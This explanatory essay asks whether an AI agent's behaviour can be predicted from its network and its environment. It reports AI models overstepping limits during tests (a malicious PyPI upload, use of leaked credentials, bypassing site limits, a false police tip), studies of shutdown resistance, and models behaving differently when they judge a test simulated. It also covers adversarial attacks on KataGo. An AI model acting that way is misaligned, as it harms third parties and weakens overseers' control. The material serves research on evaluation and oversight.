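| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

If a wish to survive had driven the resistance, the threat of being wiped should have brought it back. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs, in the last three versions. The results fit an agent that had misread what its user wanted, which is part of its environment. The 7% figure also makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because the team counted anything except an immediate request as resistance, even an attempt to save its work.

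One commenter on the post objected that a model may work out that staying on helps with almost any task but give clear instructions more weight. Clearer wording would then suppress the resistance without removing the reasoning behind it. The Google DeepMind team accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation is possible, but argues that behaviour in this setting depends too much on wording for it to measure such a preference. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, later found that some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. These models may not have understood that the instruction took priority over the task, so ambiguity might still be part of the cause, but it is a less convincing explanation for their behaviour.

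The agent's view of the experiment complicates both explanations. In 89% of the cases where Gemini had been told in advance to comply and still did something else, it considered in its written reasoning whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. An agent that thinks it is solving a puzzle may behave differently when it believes the shutdown is real. To find out, researchers would need a setting that the agent doesn't take for a test.

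## Can a model of the environment be recovered from the policy?

In nearly every case so far, researchers relied on their own knowledge of the dynamics. They had the equations of the aircraft, the rules of Sokoban, or a grid in which they could calculate the best move. If a policy already contained that information, they could get it from the network instead, and fully understanding the policy would include understanding its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy does contain this information if the agent is good at a wide enough range of goals. This is the strongest theoretical challenge to the idea that explaining a network leaves its environment unexplained.

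### Asking the agent to bet

The theorem concerns an agent whose input is a goal and what it has seen so far. It assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and dynamics that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, can get from any state to any other, and never acts at random. The original corridor doesn't meet these assumptions because the agent can't return from its exits. Suppose instead that the agent walks up and down an icy corridor without exits, where "down" in cell 2 leads to cell 3 with probability 0.8.

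A goal is a sequence of steps, such as "reach cell 2, go down, and be in cell 3 next", or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

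To find the 0.8, a researcher gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. Both require it to try to go down from cell 2 ten times, returning to cell 2 after each attempt. If its first action is "up", it succeeds only if at most k of the attempts lead to cell 3. If its first action is "down", it succeeds only if more than k do. The first action therefore indicates how slippery the agent expects the floor to be.

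The number of successes in 10 attempts, each with a 0.8 probability of success, follows a binomial distribution. The chance of more than seven successes is 68%, and the chance of more than eight is 38%, so a perfect agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 7 and on "at most k" from k = 8. The researcher raises k from 0 and notes where the bet changes, which is at the median of the distribution. The median is always within one of the average, which is 8 here, so dividing the median by the number of attempts gives an estimate of the probability, in this case exactly 0.8.

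An imperfect agent may switch at a slightly different k. If δ is 0.5, it can choose the worse bet only when that bet is at least half as likely to win as the better one. At k = 8 the chances are 62% and 38%, so it might choose wrongly. It has to choose correctly at k = 7, where the chances are 68% and 32%, and at k = 9, where they are 89% and 11%. The switch therefore comes at 8 or 9, so the estimate is 0.8 or 0.9.

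The researcher only needs the agent's first action for each goal, so the agent never has to walk the corridor. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

### How accurate is the recovered model?

Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ of a transition probability P satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Each attempt adds two steps to the goal and the bet adds one, so a depth of 101 allows 50 attempts. For P = 0.5 and a perfect agent, the bound on the error is √(0.5/100), or about 0.07. The argument about the median already gives a tighter limit of 1/50, or 0.02. The bound is more informative about poor agents. If δ is 0.9, the agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best one, and the bound is 0.22 at depth 101 but falls to 0.07 at depth 1,001. An agent that fails most long goals can therefore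 still reveal the dynamics, provided it succeeds at least a tenth as often as the best agent on every one of them.

The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. Suppose a machine has a 0.5% chance of breaking at each step, the probability the forecaster got wrong in Lobel and Parr's example. In 50 attempts it will probably not break, so a perfect agent bets on no breakdowns and the researcher estimates the probability as zero. The estimate stays at zero until the goal includes at least 139 attempts. The theorem assumes the agent can always get back to every state, so it doesn't cover permanent breakdowns, where such an error does the most harm.

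### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five next states. They trained ten agents on each amount of random experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps. They also used a simpler type of bet, in which the agent chooses between producing a certain result n times in a row and avoiding it k times in a row. If the result has a probability of 0.8, producing it 50 times in a row is about as likely as avoiding it seven times in a row so, as before, the point where the agent switches from one option to the other identifies the probability.

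The average errors in the recovered probabilities were:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 200 | 0.155 | 0.073 | 0.031 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

All the agents did as badly as possible on some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The method still worked fairly well, because the agents did well on average. Deeper goals eventually stopped helping, probably because the method can't recover more than the agent has learned. Ten thousand random steps give roughly 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries typically gives an error of about 0.03.

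However, each of these agents had an explicit model. It estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with them, and the researchers hid those estimates from the recovery method. The experiment shows that the method can extract a model from an agent that has one, but not that it would also work on a network trained without a model, like the Sokoban agents. The goals are also strange because they require the agent to judge which of two very unlikely outcomes is more likely. Fifty successes in a row at a probability of 0.8, for example, happen about once in 70,000 tries. A planner with an explicit model can calculate the answer, but ordinary training would do little to teach a network to make such comparisons.

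### Agents with short or few goals

Some competent agents' policies reveal nothing about the environment's dynamics. Suppose an agent only receives goals about the next step, such as "be in cell 3 next". It does best by choosing the action most likely to work, so it needs to rank the actions but doesn't need their probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is perfect, its policy puts no limit on any single transition probability. This is because any policy is optimal in an environment where all actions have the same effects, and in such an environment that probability can be anything from 0 to 1.

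The always-down agent looks further ahead, but it has only one goal. Going down is best both on ice and on a dry floor, so the agent can learn the same policy on either, and nobody could tell from that policy which floor it was trained on. Most of the game-playing networks in earlier sections also had a single fixed objective and did not take goals as inputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Language models that follow instructions come closer to meeting its conditions.

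### The good regulator theorem

The idea that good control requires a model is much older. Conant and Ashby (1970) titled their paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. They consider a regulator that responds to each event in a system, where the event and the response together determine the outcome. They call the regulator successful if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, which they measure by entropy.

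Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same event in the same way. Suppose a regulator's responses to some event sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could make the outcomes more predictable by always choosing a response that leads to the more common one, so it isn't as successful as possible. If several responses lead to the same outcome, the simplest regulator uses only one of them. Its responses are therefore a function of the system's events, which is what Conant and Ashby mean by a model. They conclude that the brain must form models of its environment to the extent that it regulates successfully and efficiently.

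The theorem proves much less than the paper's title suggests, because the function it counts as a model can be constant. For example, if closing a valve stops the flow at any pressure, a regulator that always keeps the valve closed makes the outcome perfectly predictable and counts as a model of the pressure. Richens and colleagues object that the theorem shows only that the regulator isn't random. Predictable outcomes can also be bad. The online explainer *a straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F (177°C). Conant and Ashby acknowledged that more complicated regulators can be just as successful without being models.

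*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the theorem that covers every regulator but uses a weaker idea of a model. If a system keeps itself or its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The interpretation may be trivial, as it is for a doorstop, whose supposed belief never changes. At the other extreme is a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues place systems like Beer's circle-catching agent, which seems to manage without a model, between the two.

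Their theorem can't supply missing dynamics, because the observer uses the environment's dynamics to construct the beliefs. Richens and colleagues' theorem is a stronger challenge. It defines a model as a set of transition probabilities, which an observer can compare with the environment's real ones.

### Knowing the board and knowing the rules

Interpretability researchers often use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state. In a well-known example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network in 2022 to continue sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Probes on the network's activations could recover the contents of each square. These probes recover the current state of the board, while Richens and colleagues' method recovers what each action leads to. Similarly, we can't learn whether the floor is icy from a probe that reads the corridor agent's position.

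The difference matters less in Othello than in the corridor. The network receives only the moves, so it has to compute which discs each move turns over to keep its map of the board up to date. A researcher could read the map before and after many moves and reconstruct the rules from the changes. An agent that sees the whole board at every step can have an equally accurate map without computing any of those changes.

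Probes and bets also have different weaknesses. A powerful probe may compute the information itself, leading researchers to conclude wrongly that the network represents it. The betting method uses only the agent's choices, so it misses anything the agent represents but doesn't act on. For example, the activations of Luo and colleagues' grid agents indicated better moves than the ones they made, so these agents might also have bet badly.

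### World models in language-model planners

In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) compared what a network's activations reveal about the rules of a puzzle with what its outputs reveal. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model, Gemma 2, to write complete plans for two puzzles. In Blocksworld, a robot arm restacks blocks one at a time, and it can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block. In a simplified version of Logistics, aeroplanes carry packages between locations.

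Emami and colleagues trained some models on plans they call optimal, which came from a conventional planning program. They trained others on random sequences of valid actions, with or without returns to earlier states. On new problems the same size as those in training, the models that wrote only actions reached the goal at least 97% of the time on average.

The researchers then stopped each model partway through a plan and listed every possible next action, valid or not. From the middle layers onwards, a linear probe could separate valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, whichever plans the model had trained on. The researchers also checked whether the model itself gave every valid action a higher probability than every invalid one. The results for Blocksworld were:

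| Training plans | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | All valid actions ranked above invalid ones | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 97% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, never returning to a state | 99% | 36% | 53% | 0% |
| Optimal | 100% | 9% | 59% | 6% |

The model trained on optimal plans solved every problem of the size it was trained on but ranked the actions correctly only 9% of the time. It had learned which action to take next, but its training did little to make its output separate valid but unhelpful actions from invalid ones. That distinction was still present in its activations. Anyone who saw only the output would have badly underestimated what the network represented about the rules, which is a good reason to examine the activations too.

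The recovered model was incomplete. Emami and colleagues also trained probes to read the state after each action. In Blocksworld, these probes predicted perfectly whether the arm was empty but predicted poorly which block was on which. A list of valid actions doesn't include what each action changes, so it isn't a transition function. The researchers also didn't test whether the models use any of these representations when planning.

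The results on larger problems give some reason to doubt it. Adding blocks doesn't change the rules, and the probes for valid actions still worked well with 6 to 10 blocks. Yet the model trained on ordinary random sequences, which ranked actions best on familiar problems, never reached the goal on larger ones.

### Random choices and hidden states

Two papers relax the assumptions of Richens and colleagues' theorem. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, allows the agent to act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. The limit is necessary for this type of bet, because an agent that always tosses a coin wins at least half as often as the best agent, but nothing about the environment can be recovered from its choices. The resulting bound is looser, at about 0.11 instead of 0.07 for P = 0.5, 50 attempts and δ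 = 0. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also allows randomness and shows that the agent only needs to do well on average over the betting goals. This helps explain why the method worked in the 20-state experiment.

The two papers seem to disagree about agents that can't see the full state. Cifuentes proves that a researcher can still recover the dynamics, while Nayebi argues that good performance doesn't guarantee this. Their conclusions differ because Cifuentes's goals refer to the real states, even if the agent can't observe them. For example, an agent walking the corridor in total darkness could make the right bet and then move at random until it had gone down from cell 2 ten times, without knowing when it had done so. It would need to know the probability of 0.8 only for its first action, the bet.

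Cifuentes notes that if the goals instead refer to what the agent observes, an agent in total darkness can be optimal without knowing the dynamics. Nayebi proves that in partially observed environments, an agent that does well on a suitable set of prediction tasks must have a memory that separates histories with sufficiently different futures. A researcher might recover the agent's predictions of its own observations this way, but different hidden dynamics can produce the same observations. Outside games, agents usually observe only part of their environment. A web agent, for instance, sees a page but not the database behind it.

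### Which environment does the model describe?

Even with a fully visible state, the researcher needs a lot of outside knowledge to use the method. To ask about cell 3, the researcher has to know that cell 3 exists and how to express it in a goal the agent can process. The theorem therefore doesn't affect the claim that researchers need the environment to name what a network represents. The number of questions also grows quickly with the size of the environment. The experiment's 20 states and 5 actions give 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but a million states and 10 actions would give 10 trillion. Richens and colleagues call for methods that scale better.

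The researcher also needs evidence from the environment that the agent is competent. Suppose we reverse the corridor's controls after training and ask the agent the same questions. Its weights haven't changed, so it places the same bets, and we recover a model in which "down" still leads down. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent is no longer competent, but we couldn't discover that from the weights. An agent with memory might adapt after a few moves, but only by using new information from the environment.

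The method therefore recovers something closer to the agent's beliefs than to the facts. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the method returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. The model matches the real dynamics only if the agent is also competent in the real environment.

A model recovered from an agent's policy may still be wrong about a new environment. For example, nothing in the training of Bellot and colleagues' medical AI could show how patients on a second drug would respond. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes in its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

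Nayebi also points out that even exact transition probabilities generally don't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. If two treatments each cure half of all patients, the probabilities are the same whether they cure the same half or opposite halves.

When its conditions hold, the theorem weakens the case for needing a separate model of the environment. A researcher who fully understood a general agent's policy could recover the environment's dynamics from it and use them to simulate the agent. A robot that carries out many different tasks in one unchanging warehouse might come close to these conditions. Even there, what the robot brings about still depends on the warehouse, and the policy only contains a copy of the warehouse's dynamics.

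Richens and colleagues hope that people will use such methods to oversee agents in domains that only the agents can model. Overseers would then have no independent account of the dynamics to check the recovered model against. They could judge it only by how well the agent had performed so far, and they would still have to find out whether the environment had changed since then.

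## Can an agent's behaviour be predicted without running it?

Even with a full explanation of an agent's network and exact knowledge of its environment's dynamics, researchers still have to combine the two to find out what will happen. For the corridor agent, this takes a few seconds of arithmetic. For an agent that acts thousands of times in a complicated world, it might take as much work as running the agent. Peter Park (2022) argues in *The limited upside of interpretability* that this is plausible for advanced AI, and that mechanistic interpretability will therefore do little to help people predict its behaviour.

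### Computational irreducibility

Park takes his central idea from *The Limits to Prediction in Ecological Systems*, a paper by Beckage and colleagues. A system is computationally irreducible if no simplified model can predict its future state without going through the intermediate steps. The solar system is reducible, because astronomers can predict the Earth's position millions of years ahead without working through every moment in between. The tank with the normal valve is reducible too. Its pressure cycles through 4, 5 and 6, and a million divided by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the pressure after a million steps will be 5.

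Park's example of an irreducible system is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at each step by a fixed rule based on their neighbours. Changing one cell at the start can completely change the later pattern. Nothing in the system is random, and the rule may be very short, but for some automata nobody has found a quicker way to get the thousandth row than to compute the 999 before it.

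Beckage and colleagues give three reasons why ecosystems tend to be irreducible. It is hard to say in advance which features of a habitat will matter, the species interact in complicated ways, and their interactions can create situations that have never existed before. Park thinks all three probably apply to artificial general intelligence acting in the world.

He calls it plausible, by analogy with ecosystems, genomes and brains, that AI agents can be irreducible, but he does not prove it for any agent. His strongest statement, "There is no shortcut, such as one based on the agent's internal data", applies to agents he has already assumed to be irreducible, so it mostly restates the definition. The argument therefore depends on how far the analogy with biology holds.

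Park's main cautionary example is the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to build a predictive model of the brain, which he believes failed because of irreducibility. Beren, a commenter who had worked in neuroscience, replied that ordinary mismanagement could also explain the failure. Beren added that neural networks are far easier to study than brains, because researchers can read every activation, know exactly how training worked and experiment on identical copies. These large advantages weaken the comparison, but they would not shorten a calculation that has no shortcut. Park replied that he mainly doubts whether interpretability will progress quickly enough.

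Irreducibility concerns a system's exact future state, so it does not rule out predicting something much simpler, which is often all people need. Nobody can follow every molecule in a gas, but the ideal gas law still relates its pressure to its temperature and volume. Similarly, the safety proofs for the tank and for fast drones did not need a separate rollout for each starting point. Even the exact future of an irreducible system can be easy to forecast if the system is a computer game, because a fast computer can run a copy of the game and the agent ahead of time.

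### Would a strong chess program win?

Park accepts that coarse models can make reliable predictions of limited scope. He expects these models to come from observed behaviour and simple theory, such as game theory, rather than from the details of a network. Erik, a commenter on his post, argued that network details could also support coarse predictions.

Erik agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's exact actions without running it. But people can still predict that the chess program AlphaZero will win, even though they can't predict its exact moves. If researchers examined an unfamiliar chess network and found that it searches through possible moves and assigns high values to positions where it is clearly winning, they could reasonably guess, before it had played a game, that it plays well. Similarly, they might find that an AI checks whether it is still in a training sandbox, and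 that changing the result of this check makes it start scamming people. Erik called this example unrealistically optimistic but said that Park's argument doesn't rule it out.

Park answered that a researcher would have to be extremely lucky to extract such facts quickly, and that running the AI in a secure facility, like the laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, would yield information faster. Erik objected that this can't replace interpretability, because to find out by observation whether an AI is deceptive, researchers have to give it a real opportunity to cause harm or fool it into thinking it has one.

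In a later reply, Park argued that a model of deceptive intent based on a network's internals is guaranteed to hold only in the environments where researchers have tested it. Another commenter pointed out that almost no science offers guarantees outside tested conditions. Chemistry is good at predicting new cases while ecology is bad at it, and it is hard to know in advance which one interpretability will resemble. The commenter's point seems right, and it makes irreducibility a matter of degree rather than the yes-or-no question Park posed.

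Erik's chess prediction also relies on information from outside the network. Recognising a winning position requires knowing the rules, as with the checkmate that Leela missed. If a tournament awarded each game to the player who got checkmated, the same network would still deliver checkmate and would lose those games. The prediction also assumes something about the opponent, who is part of the program's environment because they make every second move.

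### Beating a superhuman Go program

Go is a good test of such predictions because its best programs had seemed even more likely to win than a strong chess player. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents specifically to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program.

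KataGo combines a network with a search through possible continuations, and it learned by playing against itself. The adversaries learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They also searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict its replies. Wang and colleagues let them run that network on any position but not read its weights.

When KataGo played without search, one adversary beat it in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early. Two passes in a row end the game, and the computer rules KataGo trained with gave it no points for territory that still contained enemy stones. Human players normally remove hopeless stones before counting, so KataGo would probably have won with the same moves under their rules.

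Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training against this defended version, they got a new adversary with a different method. It lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. This adversary also beat the original KataGo, without the passing defence:

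| Positions KataGo searched per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each, so they could be off by more than ten percentage points. Still, KataGo lost most of its games even when it searched 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

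KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. Anyone who had read that estimate from the network would have made the same wrong prediction.

### What "superhuman" assumed about the opponents

The adversary beats KataGo but loses even to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. No single scale of playing strength can represent these results.

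Wang and colleagues used the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means winning about ten games for every loss, to estimate that KataGo was superhuman. They started with another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. They assumed that ELF OpenGo would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, although they note that a 20–0 record is statistically compatible with a win rate as low as 83%. They then used games between programs to estimate the differences in strength, and added these up to compare KataGo with the top human. When KataGo searched about 500 positions per move, its estimated rating was more than 600 points above the top human's.

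This calculation assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A will beat C. That assumption is reasonable among professionals and programs that play ordinary Go, and KataGo is probably superhuman against them. It failed for opponents who look for one particular weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. On a public server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program, and he also won after giving it a nine-stone head start.

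Coarse prediction can still work despite these results. For example, the prediction that KataGo will lose to someone who plays the ring strategy carried over to other programs. People used the strategy to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and others. The trained adversary did much worse against programs it had not met, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, but its search still assumed that they would reply like KataGo.

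Interpretability contributed only after the weakness had been found. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations for two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was closed in one and open in the other. The activations diverged strongly in a few channels of layer 26. A researcher might in principle have found these channels before the weakness was known, but would have needed a reason to compare rings with near-identical shapes that were not rings.

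Defences helped against the opponents their designers had in mind. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring strategy was under way. The original adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 KataGo network that searched just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much computing as before. It won 47% of 400 games when the new KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it searched 100,000. The adversary still captured rings, but in a slightly different way. Wang and colleagues think that giving KataGo much more training of this kind might eventually make it take too much computing to exploit.

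In some positions, whoever plays next in a certain corner loses stones there, so a player who is ahead should pass. The ban on early passing forced the defended KataGo to play and lose the stones. Another adversary learned to set up these positions consistently, though it lost to the undefended program. The problem was hard to see in ordinary games, where the defended version won 456 of 1,000 against the original.

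### What a test run can show

KataGo's many wins were good evidence that it would beat ordinary opponents but poor evidence that it would beat an adversary. Similarly, any rollout is evidence about how the agent behaves in the environment where the rollout happens. If an agent behaves well in 100 independent runs, its failure rate under those conditions is probably below 3%, but that bound doesn't apply to different conditions.

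Even under fixed conditions, a few runs can give a misleading picture of an agent's behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. If each run has a 21% chance of such an action, a test of five runs will miss it about 31% of the time.

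Park's advice to run an agent in its exact environment has another cost, because in a real environment the test itself has real effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action by Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
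- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It considers the real-world impact of the cases found so far to be minimal.

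*Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test, and that the error came to light only two months later. On a replica of the website it used, the same text would have reached nobody. Even on the real website, the tip's effect depended on how the police handled it, and it ended up marked as spam, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

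*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. This prevents tests from sending forms to real agencies. But the tests now run in a different environment from the one where customers use the models, so their results are informative only to the extent that the substitute environment is realistic.

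### When the testers are wrong about the test

Researchers can also be mistaken about which environment they are using. In an alignment assessment from September 2026, Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. The same commands could not have reached these systems from the sealed environment the testers thought they had built.

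Anthropic restarted the models from points in the original runs and edited the evidence to find out how much their behaviour depended on what they saw. Hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped its attack in the original run as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most of the repeated runs. The original run alone would have made that model seem much more cautious than it was.

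Anthropic had reported milder recklessness and biased reasoning in its models before, but its pre-release tests did not reveal how severe this misbehaviour could become. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. When Anthropic later built a simulated exercise of this kind, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%.

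The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world. It is hard to tell from a simulation whether a model would hold back if it believed the targets were real, which is the difficulty Erik raised about learning from observation alone.

Looking inside the network might help, because researchers could check whether it represents its surroundings as real without letting it act on them. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with, or more confident than, its internal state. Erik hoped interpretability would provide coarse facts of this sort, but this evidence came from studying an attack that had already happened.

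## Which facts about the world must be known to predict an agent's effects?

Anthropic's testers could read every command their model wrote, but they were wrong about which computers would receive it. Anyone who wants to predict an agent's effects needs that fact and several others about the world. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, put most of them into one formula, for a single step of a system in which a neural network acts on camera images:

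next state = s + (F(s) + B·u(h(s, ξ)) + ε)·δ

Here s is the current state and u is the policy, which is the only part of the analysis that is in the network. The sensor h turns the state into an image, which also depends on conditions ξ such as lighting and weather. B converts the policy's output into a physical effect, F describes how the state changes without any action, ε stands for disturbances, and δ is the length of the step. The analysis also needs a set of starting states and a set of unsafe ones.

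### What a forecast for a braking car needs

Akinwande and colleagues' main example is a car that has to stop for a stationary obstacle. Without braking, the car slows by 2.53 metres per second every second, and full braking adds another 5.40. Suppose the policy brakes fully once it estimates from the camera image that the obstacle is 30 metres away or less, and the car is travelling at 20 metres per second when it starts braking. If everything works, the car stops after 20²/(2 × 7.93) = 25.2 metres, with 4.8 metres to spare.

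The forecaster has to know how states of the world produce observations. In low sun, the network might overestimate every distance by 10 metres. The car then brakes 10 metres later and hits the obstacle at 5.7 metres per second. Someone who knew how the network responds to every possible image, but not which image low sun produces, would have predicted a safe stop.

The network outputs a number, and the brakes determine what effect that number has. If worn brakes supply half the usual force, the car needs 38.2 metres to stop and crashes at 9.3 metres per second, even though the camera and the network work perfectly. For a software agent, the equivalent facts are what its commands do and where they go.

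The dynamics include changes that happen without any action. On a downhill road, the car might lose only 0.5 metres per second every second when it isn't braking. It would then need 33.9 metres to stop, so a forecast made for a flat road would be too short.

The starting situation matters because a car sometimes starts where it can't avoid a crash, and the frequency of such starts sets a minimum crash rate. For example, if a parked truck hides the obstacle until the car is 20 metres away, a car travelling at 20 metres per second can't avoid it. The same network would crash on at least 0.1% of approaches if one in 1,000 began this way, and on at least 2% if one in 50 did.

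The effects of the car's actions also depend on how other agents respond. Suppose another car follows 15 metres behind, at the same speed and with the same brakes. If its driver reacts in half a second, it travels 10 metres before it starts to slow, and both cars stop safely. If the driver takes a full second, it travels 20 metres and hits the braking car. Similarly, the predictions that KataGo would win failed because they depended on its opponents playing ordinary Go.

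Finally, someone has to decide which outcomes count as harm. Akinwande and colleagues require the car to stop short of the obstacle. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar car but also requires it to end up no more than 3.5 metres from the vehicle ahead. A car that stops 4.8 metres away meets the first requirement but not the second. Without a requirement, a forecaster could predict the car's path perfectly and still not know whether it counts as a failure.

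### How the question changes what a forecaster needs

Predicting that the car will stop with exactly 4.8 metres to spare requires exact values for its speed, the brakes, the slope and the camera's error on that approach, though few real forecasts need this much detail.

To predict the probability of failure, a forecaster needs to know how often the conditions that cause it occur. Suppose that low sun affects 5% of approaches, 2% of cars have worn brakes, the two are independent, and either one causes a crash. The crash rate is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. In a town where low sun affects 20% of approaches, the crash rate is 21.6%. The forecaster needs accurate frequencies, but doesn't need to know what will happen on any particular approach.

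To guarantee that the car never crashes, we need to know only limits, as with the valve. The car stops in time if it never exceeds 20 metres per second at the 30-metre mark, the camera never overestimates the distance, and full braking always slows the car by at least 6.67 metres per second every second. It doesn't matter how much better the brakes are than that. But the limits must hold even in rare cases, so the guarantee fails if low sun can ever occur.

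### Replacing the camera with a learned model

The equations for the car's movement fit on one line, but no known formula calculates the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image from the distance and the weather. Researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the camera and analyse it together with the policy. Earlier work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a state and random noise into an image. The noise has no physical meaning, so a proof that covers a range of noise values doesn't correspond to any particular range of weather.

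Akinwande and colleagues instead trained a small network whose extra inputs are physical quantities, each with a lower and an upper limit. A proof can then cover every image the learned camera produces within those limits. The proof also allows conditions to change independently at every step, 20 times a second. Real weather doesn't change this abruptly, so the proof covers more cases than it needs to, which makes it harder to obtain but no less valid.

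They divided the starting states, up to 60 metres from the obstacle and up to 30 metres per second, into 10,000 cells. For each cell they first ran simulations to look for a crash. If they found none, they tried to prove the cell safe by working forwards from it and, where that failed, by also working backwards from the obstacle, much as Bak and Tran did for ACAS Xu. The table compares their results with those of a 2025 method by Feiyang Cai and colleagues:

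| Learned camera | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN, greyscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| GAN, greyscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New model, colour | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The crashes make the policy look worse than it is. Under the car's equations, about 32% of these starting states lead to a collision even with full braking from the first moment, so most of the roughly 3,500 crash cells result from the choice of starting range.

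The complete result is also for the less realistic camera model. On a measure of structural similarity where 1 means identical images, the greyscale GAN scored 0.449 on simulator images it hadn't trained on, and the new colour model scored 0.823. For the colour version, 1,822 of the undecided cells had not been analysed yet, and Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 GPU-hours in total.

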